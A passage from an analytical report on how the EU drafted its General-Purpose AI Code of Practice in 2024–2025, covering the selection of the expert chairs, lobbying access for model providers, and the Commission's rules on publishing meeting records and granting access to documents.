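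| Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | PhD candidate at Cambridge; former adviser to the UK technology secretary |
| Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Chair, company governance | Fellow at Stanford; member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 |
| Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Vice-chair, company governance | Researcher on AI regulation; formerly deputy director of the research group GovAI |
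| Anka Reuel (Germany) | Vice-chair, company governance | PhD candidate in computer science at Stanford |

Ten of the 13, including four of the five chairs, are listed under EU countries, but these are evidently their nationalities. According to their biographies, only Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and Privitera had their main post in the EU. Seven worked at universities in the United States, Canada or Britain, three of them at Stanford. Three had worked for the British government, and two of them, Zacherl and Rajkumar, had helped set up its AI Safety Institute. The EU drew on the places where research on the most advanced models was concentrated, and on people who had already helped set up a public body to test them.

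The group was strongest in AI research, AI policy and law. None of the biographies lists a current job at a model provider, and only Zacherl's lists a former job at a developer of such models. Nobody in the group came from a consumer organisation, a trade union or an association of authors, because interest groups sat in the plenary and the chairs were supposed to be neutral. As a result, rightsholders, who had a direct stake in the copyright chapter, depended on two law professors to weigh their comments against the companies'.

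### The missing declarations

The announcement contains neither the experts' declarations of interests nor their full CVs. Its biographies cover jobs, research topics and honours, but not shareholdings, consulting work or the funding of the experts' research. Schaake's, for instance, mentions "a number of not-for-profit Boards" without naming them.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, who were among the experts selected, wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025 that the selection had considered independence, "including absence of financial interests". This is stricter than the call, which ruled out only interests that could affect a person's independence. An expert with a small holding in a technology fund might pass the call's test but fail the stricter one. Without the declarations, readers of the announcement could not tell which test the AI Office had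 applied.

None of this is evidence that any of the 13 had a conflict of interest. The AI Office had collected the declarations with the applications and could judge them. But publishing them would have taken very little effort and would have let others check its judgement, in a procedure where nobody else had a vote.

### The objections in Parliament

Six days before the kick-off, the AI Office had not yet named any chairs. Three MEPs, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission in writing how it was choosing them. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet) reports that the MEPs also asked how the chairs could deliver an adequate code in so little time. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the three were worried about the chairs' international expertise. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*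 (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had championed the code, had resigned on 16 September.

The three came from the centre-right, the liberals and the Greens, groups that had disagreed about much of the AI Act, so the complaint was hardly partisan. It was also not new. In April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) had asked in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* how the Commission would choose the head of the AI Office. They wanted an international expert who could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts" and asked whether the candidates would appear at public hearings in the Parliament. The Commission gave the post to Lucilla Sioli, one of its own directors. Both times, the MEPs wanted a visible procedure for a job that the Commission considered its own to fill.

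Kroet reported that the Commission had not replied by the day it announced the 13 names. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* lists a question on the appointments under the date 5 December 2024, three weeks after the experts had published their first draft and too late for an answer to change the selection.

The Commission's explanation on 30 September was too thin for a rejected applicant to learn why someone else was preferred. One sentence of the announcement lists the criteria as expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The call had not included the last two, but it had included the ability to run a complex process, which the announcement omits. The announcement gives only one example of the mix of skills, the pairing of a copyright lawyer with an AI researcher at the head of the first working group. It does not state how many people applied, who assessed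 them or how much weight each criterion carried, and it does not identify the coordinating chair that the call had promised.

The MEPs were also concerned about international expertise and time. The participation of Bengio and researchers from Stanford and Oxford largely addressed the first concern. The second proved justified, since the code came out more than two months late.

### The case for merit

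Zenner and Kutterer had argued in advance that the AI Office should choose "by merit", by which they meant strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models and practical experience of running committees at European or international level. Zenner was not neutral in the dispute with the Commission, because he ran Voss's parliamentary office. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and an adviser to SaferAI, a nonprofit.

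Zenner and Kutterer expected choosing experts on merit to conflict with other aims. The EU usually balances its appointments by country and gender, but many of the leading experts on AI safety worked outside the EU. Zenner and Kutterer wanted strong EU representation because they thought the code should reflect EU values. They also wanted a significant number of well-known international experts, who would give the code legitimacy and make it easier for foreign companies to accept. Companies could refuse to sign the code, so they wanted independent drafters whom both the companies and their critics would trust.

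The 13 appointments look like a compromise along these lines. Appointing Europeans who worked abroad met the demands for both EU nationals and frontier expertise. Five of the 13 were women. Committee experience was less evenly spread. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament and Peukert had chaired a European society of copyright scholars, but the biographies of several vice-chairs show more research and policy advice than management of large negotiations. If the commentator in Tech Policy Press is right about the vice-chairs' contribution, the uneven experience did less harm than Zenner and Kutterer might have feared, and the AI Office gained from appointing people young enough to be close to the technology.

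### The expert group of 2018 and the marking code of 2025

The Commission had used a different approach for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which it appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the 52-member group. Employees of companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch were full members, alongside academics and civil society groups, and negotiated the text directly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, also a member, complained in 2019 that only four of the 52 were ethicists. He had helped to draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he wrote that industry representatives had successfully pressed to have that phrase removed.

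One advantage of such a group over independent chairs is that the people who must live with a text have agreed to it. But the 2018 guidelines were not binding, while the code of practice shows companies how to comply with a law that carries fines. Letting companies help write the code would have let them help define their own compliance. The 2024 procedure excluded them from the drafting, though they kept separate access to the people who did it.

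The AI Office repeated the procedure in autumn 2025 for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, which covers duties for AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Applications closed on 9 October 2025. As the European Commission's call had announced, the AI Office again appointed the chairs and vice-chairs itself, this time for two working groups. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the work, more than 187 participants took part, and the code was published on 10 June 2026.

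The conditions had hardly changed. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* reports that the work was again unpaid and that the chairs' declarations and CVs "may be made public". The call also barred anyone from being both a participant and a chair. Even after a year of experience with the first code, the AI Office did not commit to publishing the declarations. It was more open about the meetings. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) offers the minutes of the first workshops and a list of participants for public download.

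## October 2024 to July 2025: how the code was drafted and who had access to the drafters

The 13 experts started with about 430 responses to a public consultation that had closed on 18 September 2024, according to slides that the European AI Office (2025) later showed participants. They published their first draft on 14 November, little more than six weeks after their appointment. According to the European Commission, they based it on the consultation and on one workshop with providers of general-purpose AI models. The providers had therefore discussed the code with the experts before a draft existed, while everyone else had only the written consultation and the crowded kick-off meeting.

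### A drafting round

The experts wrote three drafts and a final text, and the steps between one draft and the next were much the same each time. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes most of the first full round, which took five weeks:

1. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November. Participants received it through Futurium, an online platform, and had two weeks to comment in writing, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.
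2. The four working groups met between 18 and 21 November. Participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' own questions in polls.
3. The plenary met on 22 November and heard a summary of the working group meetings.
4. Written comments closed at noon on 28 November. The chairs received 354 submissions.
5. Model providers gave the chairs their views in separate workshops.
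6. The chairs reported to a group of national experts under the AI Board on 27 November, to the Board itself on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December.
7. The chairs published the second draft on 19 December.

The chairs had three weeks between the comment deadline and the second draft. Reading every submission would have meant about 17 a day, including weekends, on top of their regular jobs.

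| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
| Working group meetings | 18–21 November | 13–17 January | Week of 17 March |
| Provider workshops | Before 19 December | Week of 20 January | Week of 24 March |
| Summary for the plenary | 22 November | 27 January | 28 March |
| Written comments due | 28 November | 15 January | 30 March |

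The timetable was sometimes awkward for participants. In January, written comments were due before the meetings on company governance and on copyright, so members of those groups had to comment before hearing the chairs explain the text. The model providers met the chairs the following week, after the deadline had passed for everyone. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came about three weeks late. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had not explained the delay and that the draft then arrived without notice. They also said that they sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion.

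By the third draft, the code had 18 commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Two, on transparency and copyright, applied to all providers, and the other 16 applied only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Stakeholders commented heavily throughout the drafting. In a closing message, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC posted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 feedback responses over the three drafts, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,400 stakeholders, though the Commission's press release gives the number of stakeholders as "over 1,000". Responses on the general feedback form fell from 354 on the first draft to 229 on the second and 158 on the third. The later drafts also had separate forms for particular working groups,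 which may explain some of the fall. The form on risk assessment drew 150 responses on the second draft and 107 on the third.

### The minutes of the provider workshops

The AI Office held the first provider workshop on 23 October 2024, and its timeline lists the late March 2025 workshops as the fourth. In the July 2024 call, the European Commission said it would make the workshop discussions transparent, for example by sharing minutes with everyone in the plenary, but it did not promise the same to the public.

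The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) then described the planned minutes as "high-level" and said the workshops would follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Companies are more likely to explain how their internal testing works, or where it falls short, if competitors and journalists cannot quote them. But nobody could use such minutes to trace a change in the code to a particular company. The minutes might show that providers disliked a measure on outside testing, for example, but not which providers had objected.

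It is unclear whether participants received even the minutes. In December 2024 the European Commission wrote that minutes had been taken and that all plenary participants would get them. Four months later, sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had never distributed them. No published reply from the Commission addresses this.

The Commission has treated the minutes as existing. In December 2025, the researcher who formally requested the names of the individual participants also asked for other documents on the drafting. The Commission missed its own extended deadline, described the types of document it held and in February 2026 proposed that the researcher choose 15. The researcher objected to the limit but asked for five sets of workshop minutes, among many other documents. Five would fit the four rounds of provider workshops up to March 2025 and a last one in July.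 The Commission later sent three replies with a total of 17 attachments. The covering messages do not identify the attachments, so the minutes may or may not be among them. The minutes would have been most useful during the drafting, when other participants could have answered the companies' arguments before the next draft.

The European Commission published minutes for the later code on marking AI-generated content, but these record meetings that providers attended with civil society groups and researchers. So they are not quite a precedent for publishing what companies tell the drafters when they meet alone.

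### The study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns on lobbying, published a joint investigation of the drafting. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and had used them to weaken the code. They relied on interviews with participants, some anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

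The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations for the plenary. The reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 companies in all. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as some European developers, such as Mistral. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend the workshops.

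In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said that there was no chat function and that people could react to a speaker only with emojis. Participants could not unmute themselves. The Commission said that they could give "verbal feedback", and some did have speaking slots, but the phrase suggests an easier exchange than most participants had. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

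The Commission rejected the conclusion. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of the procedure, in which providers had the workshops "in addition to" the plenary they shared with the other participants.

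Influence on the text is much harder to establish than access. The study compares what companies asked for with what later drafts contained, and on copyright the match is close. Google and Microsoft had objected to measures that would make them prove their compliance. The third draft replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets bought or borrowed from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The companies could have brought this about by persuading the chairs in a workshop, but the match would look the same if they had persuaded governments, if smaller firms had made the same point in writing, or if the chairs had decided for themselves that the measure was unworkable. The Google and Microsoft papers went to member states, which had their own meetings with the chairs, so any influence the papers had may have come without the workshops.

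The interviews are similarly limited because the people quoted came mostly from organisations that wanted a stricter code. One of them, the European Writers' Council, has a stake in the copyright chapter and confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it took part. The interviewees could describe how the AI Office treated them, but they had not been in the provider workshops. The study quotes none of the chairs or vice-chairs, who could have explained why they changed the text.

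IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quotes the technology industry association CCIA, which said that the final code still imposed "a disproportionate burden". Such complaints don't prove that the industry's lobbying failed, because an association that had won half of what it wanted could still make them.

### Were the developers outnumbered?

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers, according to the two campaign groups.

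Google was right about the numbers, since some 30 developers among nearly 400 organisations is about 8%. But developers were only part of the industry present. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, estimates that industry made up nearly half of the participants and civil society 11%. Industry was not a single bloc either, since a firm that builds on another company's model may want more documentation than the developer wants to provide.

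These proportions mattered less than they would have in a committee that votes, because the chairs decided what went into the code. An organisation's influence depended on whether it could get a detailed argument to the chairs and answer their questions about it. A small group in a workshop could do that far better than 1,000 people with a polling tool. Resources also mattered. According to the study, a source at a nonprofit said the big companies had more people on their policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined.

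The best defence of the separate workshops is Article 56 of the AI Act, which the legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads as giving providers a leading role and everyone else a more limited one. The code mainly addresses providers, and they know best whether a test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain therefore called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access and also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

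This justifies inviting the providers, but it does not explain why the others could not see a timely record of what the providers said, or why civil society had to wait until the last round for a workshop. The AI Office could have fixed both problems without taking anything away from the providers.

### The last three months

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The chairs then worked on the final text for more than three months, and the AI Office did not ask the whole plenary for comments again. The legal deadline of 2 May passed in the meantime.

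In May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked the Commission to keep the code "as simple as possible" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*). On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Oueslati worked on AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit. They did not name the companies or explain how they knew. If they were right, this access was a larger advantage than attending the provider workshops, which discussed drafts that everyone had.

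Nemitz and Oueslati also describe how companies could influence the code without meeting the drafters. Some people in the EU had begun to measure the code's success by the number of large companies that would sign, so any of these companies could seek changes by casting doubt on its signature. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. In the lobbying study, a civil society representative said that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures and that the drafters therefore had to give them enough to sign. The chairs would have felt this pressure under any rules on access. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have countered this pressure, because at that time it could still have made a code generally valid by an implementing act, whether or not the companies signed.

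A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists a last provider workshop on 2 July and a joint closing event on 3 July. An internal document seen by Euronews listed the final code and the "benefits of signing" as the agenda for a workshop that week. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission received and published the final text on 10 July. WITNESS, a human rights group that had followed the drafting, later criticised the "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in its statement *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* and asked the Commission to involve civil society when it updates the code.

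### How risks to fundamental rights became optional

One disputed change that can be traced from the second draft to the final text concerns the risks that providers of models with systemic risk must look for.

The second draft divided risks into two lists, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Providers had to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" on the first list, such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight. They could choose whether to address the "additional risks for consideration" on the second list, which included risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still on the first list. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for it to be moved to the second list, and it was moved in the third draft. Providers then had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact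 capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable.

The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it does not show that the chairs moved the item because the companies asked. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that developers cannot know all the ways others will use a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications with it should answer for any that infringe human rights. This is persuasive for a recruitment tool, whose maker knows that it will rank job applicants. It is less persuasive where the bias comes from the training data, because the tool's maker has usually not seen the data and cannot retrain the model.

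In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act sent Commissioner Virkkunen a letter of protest (Fortune, 2025). Seven were current or former MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Voss, Hahn and Van Sparrentak, who had questioned the selection of the chairs six months earlier. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the Council. The eight wrote that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention" of the political agreement. They called narrowing the law through a code dangerous and undemocratic, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

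Their legal argument was that the chairs had used a test for selecting models to select risks as well. A model's capabilities, they said, determine whether its provider has the extra duties. A provider with those duties must then assess every systemic risk that the model may pose, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

But the same definition also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can discriminate too, so a drafter who takes those words literally has some reason to treat discrimination differently from, say, help with building a weapon. In response, the negotiators could cite recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), an academic paper, calls the link to high-impact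 capabilities a conceptual error in the Act itself. If that is right, the chairs inherited part of the problem from the Act and could not fix that part by rewriting the code.

The final code is a compromise on fundamental rights. Its appendix includes risks to these rights among the types of risk that providers must consider, but leaves them out of the shorter list of "specified systemic risks" that every provider covered by the safety chapter must assess. Providers must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and this process must consider all the types. A provider can no longer treat discrimination as optional, but it can still examine the question and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, a conclusion it cannot reach for the specified risks.

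Benifei accepted the result, saying in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the Act's drafters had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had obtained "important concessions". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* still finds a significant gap, because large-scale discrimination could damage society as much as the risks on the shorter list.

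### The complaint about the consultancies

The AI Office hired a consortium to help with the drafting process, under a framework contract from 2022. Its members were the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Much of the work was organisational, such as preparing meetings and collecting questions. But insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the consortium also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This was more sensitive because the chairs had only a few weeks to read hundreds of submissions, and may have known some arguments mainly from a summary.

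All three members had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

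The two groups put questions to the Commission and, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), got no answer. On 4 June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera and relied on the Commission's own tender conditions, which excluded firms with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should likewise reject a contractor whose conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work independently, impartially and objectively.

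Under the rule, commercial ties matter only if they could affect this particular contract, and the Commission has wide discretion to decide whether they could. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that ties to technology firms do not automatically amount to a conflict. He considered them potentially problematic politically and democratically, though not illegal, and wanted to know whether the consultancies had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Neither the consultancies nor the Commission has publicly said that they did. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its clients' privacy. Nobody has presented a summary that distorted a participant's comments.

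Two earlier cases gave the complainants some reason for hope. In 2020 the then Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission should have been more vigilant before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study banking supervision, as Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case* reports. In the second case, the Commission hired a competition law consultancy to study merger policy, but ended the contract during the Ombudsman's inquiry because people might see the result as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023).

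That second case took more than six months from complaint to decision. The complaint about the code reached the Ombudsman five weeks before the final text appeared, too late for an inquiry of that length to change who handled the comments. Anjinho does not appear to have published a decision on it. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in spring 2026 the Ombudsman listed three open inquiries on AI in the EU administration, none about the consultancies. One was about the code, but it began with an MEP's complaint about possible discrepancies between the code and the AI Act, including on the reporting of energy consumption.

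## 2024 to 2026: what the Commission must publish about its meetings

The AI Office did not publish the minutes of its workshops with model providers, and no general rule clearly obliged it to. What the European Commission has to publish about a meeting depends on who attended and why they met. Two Commission decisions of December 2024 govern meetings with lobbyists. A public register of expert groups holds the records of official advisory bodies, including the AI Board. For other meetings, Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, lets people request records that the Commission has not published.

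| | Meetings with lobbyists | AI Board meetings | Documents on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is covered | Commissioners, their personal staff, and managers from head of unit upwards | Member state representatives, with the AI Office as secretariat | Any document the Commission holds |
| What the public gets | Date, place, subject, names of the organisations, minutes | Agenda, list of participants, minutes | The document, in full or in part |
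| How soon | Within two weeks | No fixed number of days | 15 working days, or 30 in complex cases |
| What the Commission may withhold | Names of individual lobbyists and junior staff; everything about exempt meetings | Material that the access law protects | Material that would harm, for example, commercial interests, security or an investigation |

### Meetings with lobbyists

In the Transparency Register, lobbyists describe who they are and what they lobby on, but not what they have told a particular official. Since 1 January 2025, the Commission has had to publish minutes that are meant to provide that information.

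The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) requires commissioners and their cabinets (personal staff) to publish their lobbying meetings. The Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extends nearly identical rules to managers, including heads of unit. About 1,500 officials now have to publish these meetings, up from about 400, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*.

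If an organisation is of a type that the register covers, these officials may meet it only if it is registered. Within two weeks of the meeting, the Commission must publish the basic facts and minutes that give the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. It leaves out the names of the organisation's representatives.

The Commission's duty to write minutes matters as much as its duty to publish them, because people cannot request minutes that were never written. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping* deals with a journalist's concern that the Commission did not always document high-level meetings with lobbyists.

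The rules still leave large gaps. An AI Office specialist below the rank of head of unit can meet a company without publishing anything. The Commission also need not publish:

- spontaneous or private meetings;
- meetings in the context of an administrative procedure under EU law;
- meetings at which a company makes submissions as a party to such a procedure, or answers a "direct and specific" request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise;
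- meetings with the authorities of other countries, including their diplomats.

Under the last exemption, the US mission to the EU, which pressed for a lighter code in 2025, can discuss the AI Act with senior officials without the Commission publishing minutes. The two decisions set no penalty for late or missing minutes and no minimum level of detail. They also make no exception for trade secrets in the minutes, so the official who writes the minutes has to decide what to leave out.

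The decisions would have revealed only part of the lobbying on the code of practice. The chairs and vice-chairs were outside experts, not Commission managers, so the rules did not apply when a company met them alone. But if a head of unit or anyone more senior took part in the bilateral meetings that Nemitz and Oueslati described in June 2025, the Commission should have published minutes within two weeks unless an exemption applied.

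### The AI Board and the register of expert groups

The European Commission directs readers to its Register of Expert Groups and Other Similar Entities for the AI Board's agendas, participant lists and minutes. Its 2016 rules for expert groups call for publishing agendas in due time before a meeting and timely minutes afterwards, but do not specify a number of days.

The Commission also posts a short news item after each meeting, but this is no substitute for the minutes. For instance, the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) mentions that the Board discussed the code on marking AI-generated content and endorsed three reports. It does not give any government's position.

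Board records could become useful for following enforcement, because the Board learns of model evaluations and qualified alerts before the Commission acts. An agenda item might be the first public sign of a case, if the Commission publishes it. This register does not include companies' meetings with the AI Office.

### Requests for documents

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, and any organisation registered in a member state, can request a document without giving a reason. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), which contains its rules of procedure, sets out the steps:

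1. The department concerned searches for the document and replies within 15 working days, or 30 if the request is complex.
2. If a company wrote the document, the Commission normally asks for its views and gives it at least five working days to answer. It can skip this step if the answer is obvious. The company has no veto.
3. If the department refuses, it must at least list the categories of documents it is withholding, unless the list itself would cause harm.
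4. The applicant has 15 working days to ask the Commission's Secretariat-General for a review.
5. After a second refusal, the applicant can sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

One applicant filed a request through AsktheEU and obtained the Commission's internal guidance on lobby meetings and its template for the minutes.

But the right covers only existing documents that the Commission holds, so the Commission does not have to write an account of a meeting for an applicant. It automatically deletes unregistered emails after six months, and staff need not register informal, preliminary exchanges with colleagues. The General Court (2025) limited the Commission's ability to refuse a request by saying it holds no documents. A *New York Times* journalist had asked for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer, and the Commission replied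 that it held none. The court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have them.

Transparency and access to documents accounted for 35% of the European Ombudsman's inquiries in 2025, according to The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman*. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said in The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* that she would consider an inquiry on her own initiative if the Commission had not improved its handling of requests for documents by the end of 2026.

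### The presumption of confidentiality

The Commission normally has to examine a requested document and explain what harm its release would do. Under the December 2024 rules of procedure, it instead presumes that releasing some categories of document would be harmful. It then refuses access unless the applicant demonstrates an overriding public interest, which is difficult for someone who has not seen the document.

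One of these categories covers competition cases, procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest digital companies), and "comparable administrative procedures". The presumption applies to court and authorisation proceedings only while they are ongoing. The rules set no such limit for this category, so the Commission could argue that the presumption continues after a case has closed.

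The British campaign group Privacy International objects that the Commission went further than the courts. The EU courts had accepted such presumptions for several kinds of file, including merger cases. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that no judgment had accepted one for the two digital laws when the Commission added them to its list. In an internal note of November 2024, the Commission said the list codified existing case law but cited no judgment on either law.

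In 2024 Privacy International requested documents from several merger procedures, including the Commission's correspondence with Privacy International itself. The Commission refused the whole request under a presumption against disclosure. The Ombudsman could not take up the group's complaint because the group is not based in the EU, but she opened her own inquiry into how broadly the Commission applied the presumption.

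The group is less convincing when it presents the new rules as a reaction to losing the Pfizer case, because the Commission adopted them five months before the judgment. They did come three weeks after the hearing, which had gone badly for the Commission.

The European Commission gives clarity, predictability and consistency as its reasons. It also points out that the same rules list documents it will publish without a request, including minutes of lobby meetings. The Court has accepted general presumptions in place of examining each document, as EU Law Analysis (2025) notes in a critical commentary. The disagreement is over whether the Commission can extend such a presumption to new laws by analogy.

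Investigations under the digital laws can reasonably be compared to competition cases. In both, companies hand over sensitive material under threat of a fine, and early disclosure could damage the investigation. The comparison is weaker for reports that a company must produce every year, whether or not anyone suspects it of a breach.

Anjinho took a similar position in a case about a journalist's request for the risk assessment that the social media platform X submitted under the Digital Services Act in 2023. The Commission refused to consider releasing it, citing X's commercial interests, an open investigation and an independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. On 7 May 2026 Anjinho confirmed her finding of maladministration, because the Commission had relied on a general presumption instead of assessing the report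 itself (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*). Her finding does not bind the Commission, which had not followed her earlier recommendation.

The rules of procedure do not name the AI Act. But the Commission's powers over model providers, from information requests to fines, closely resemble those in the Digital Services Act, so it could easily call a formal case against a provider a "comparable" procedure. It would be harder to apply that term to an informal compliance dialogue that never leads to a case. No court has decided either question.

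Even if the presumption does not apply, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code. The X decision may also help applicants less under the AI Act, because the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish a version of their risk assessments, while a model provider gives its technical documentation only to the authorities.

On 22 September 2025 the environmental law group ClientEarth challenged the new rules in court, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). If the court annuls the list, the Commission could still rely on the presumptions that earlier judgments support, but it would have to defend the rest case by case.

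### An example: a provider discusses its compliance

Suppose that a company visits the AI Office to discuss how it tests its most capable model for cyberattack risks.

If a company meets a Commission head of unit and argues that the Commission should change its guidelines on testing, the meeting counts as lobbying. Within two weeks, the Commission must publish on its website that the company attended, what it asked for and what the meeting concluded. The published record leaves out the names of the company's staff.

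If the company instead explains its own test results, it is doubtful whether the Commission must publish anything about the meeting. The rules on lobby meetings cover the "implementation" of legislation, which arguably includes compliance. But the Commission could reply that the company was answering a specific request for facts, or that the meeting was part of an administrative procedure. The second argument is plausible for a structured dialogue, which the AI Act provides for, but weaker for a technical compliance dialogue, which the Commission arranges informally. If only technical staff attend, the Commission does not have to publish anything.

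A citizen who suspects that such meetings take place can request all records of meetings between the AI Office and the company since August 2026. If the AI Office finds a note of a meeting, it might release the date and general subject but black out the test results, or it might invoke the presumption and refuse to release any of the note. Even a refusal would normally list the categories of documents withheld, which would confirm that records of the meetings exist. With the extension, the first answer can take six weeks, and a review adds more time.

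Citizens are least likely to obtain the test results, the weaknesses the tests revealed and the officials' assessment of whether the company broke the law. In a formal case, the company has the right to see much of the file because it is a party, but the public does not have this right.

The Commission can also disclose more than the rules require. In August 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first formal requests for information and described their subjects, but did not name the companies that received them (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

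### The inquiry into AI standards

All these rules apply only to meetings that the Commission attended or holds a record of. Most work on AI standards takes place outside such meetings. CEN and CENELEC are private European organisations made up of national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in 2023 the Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. The request covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, but the Commission could later ask the same organisations for a harmonised standard for models.

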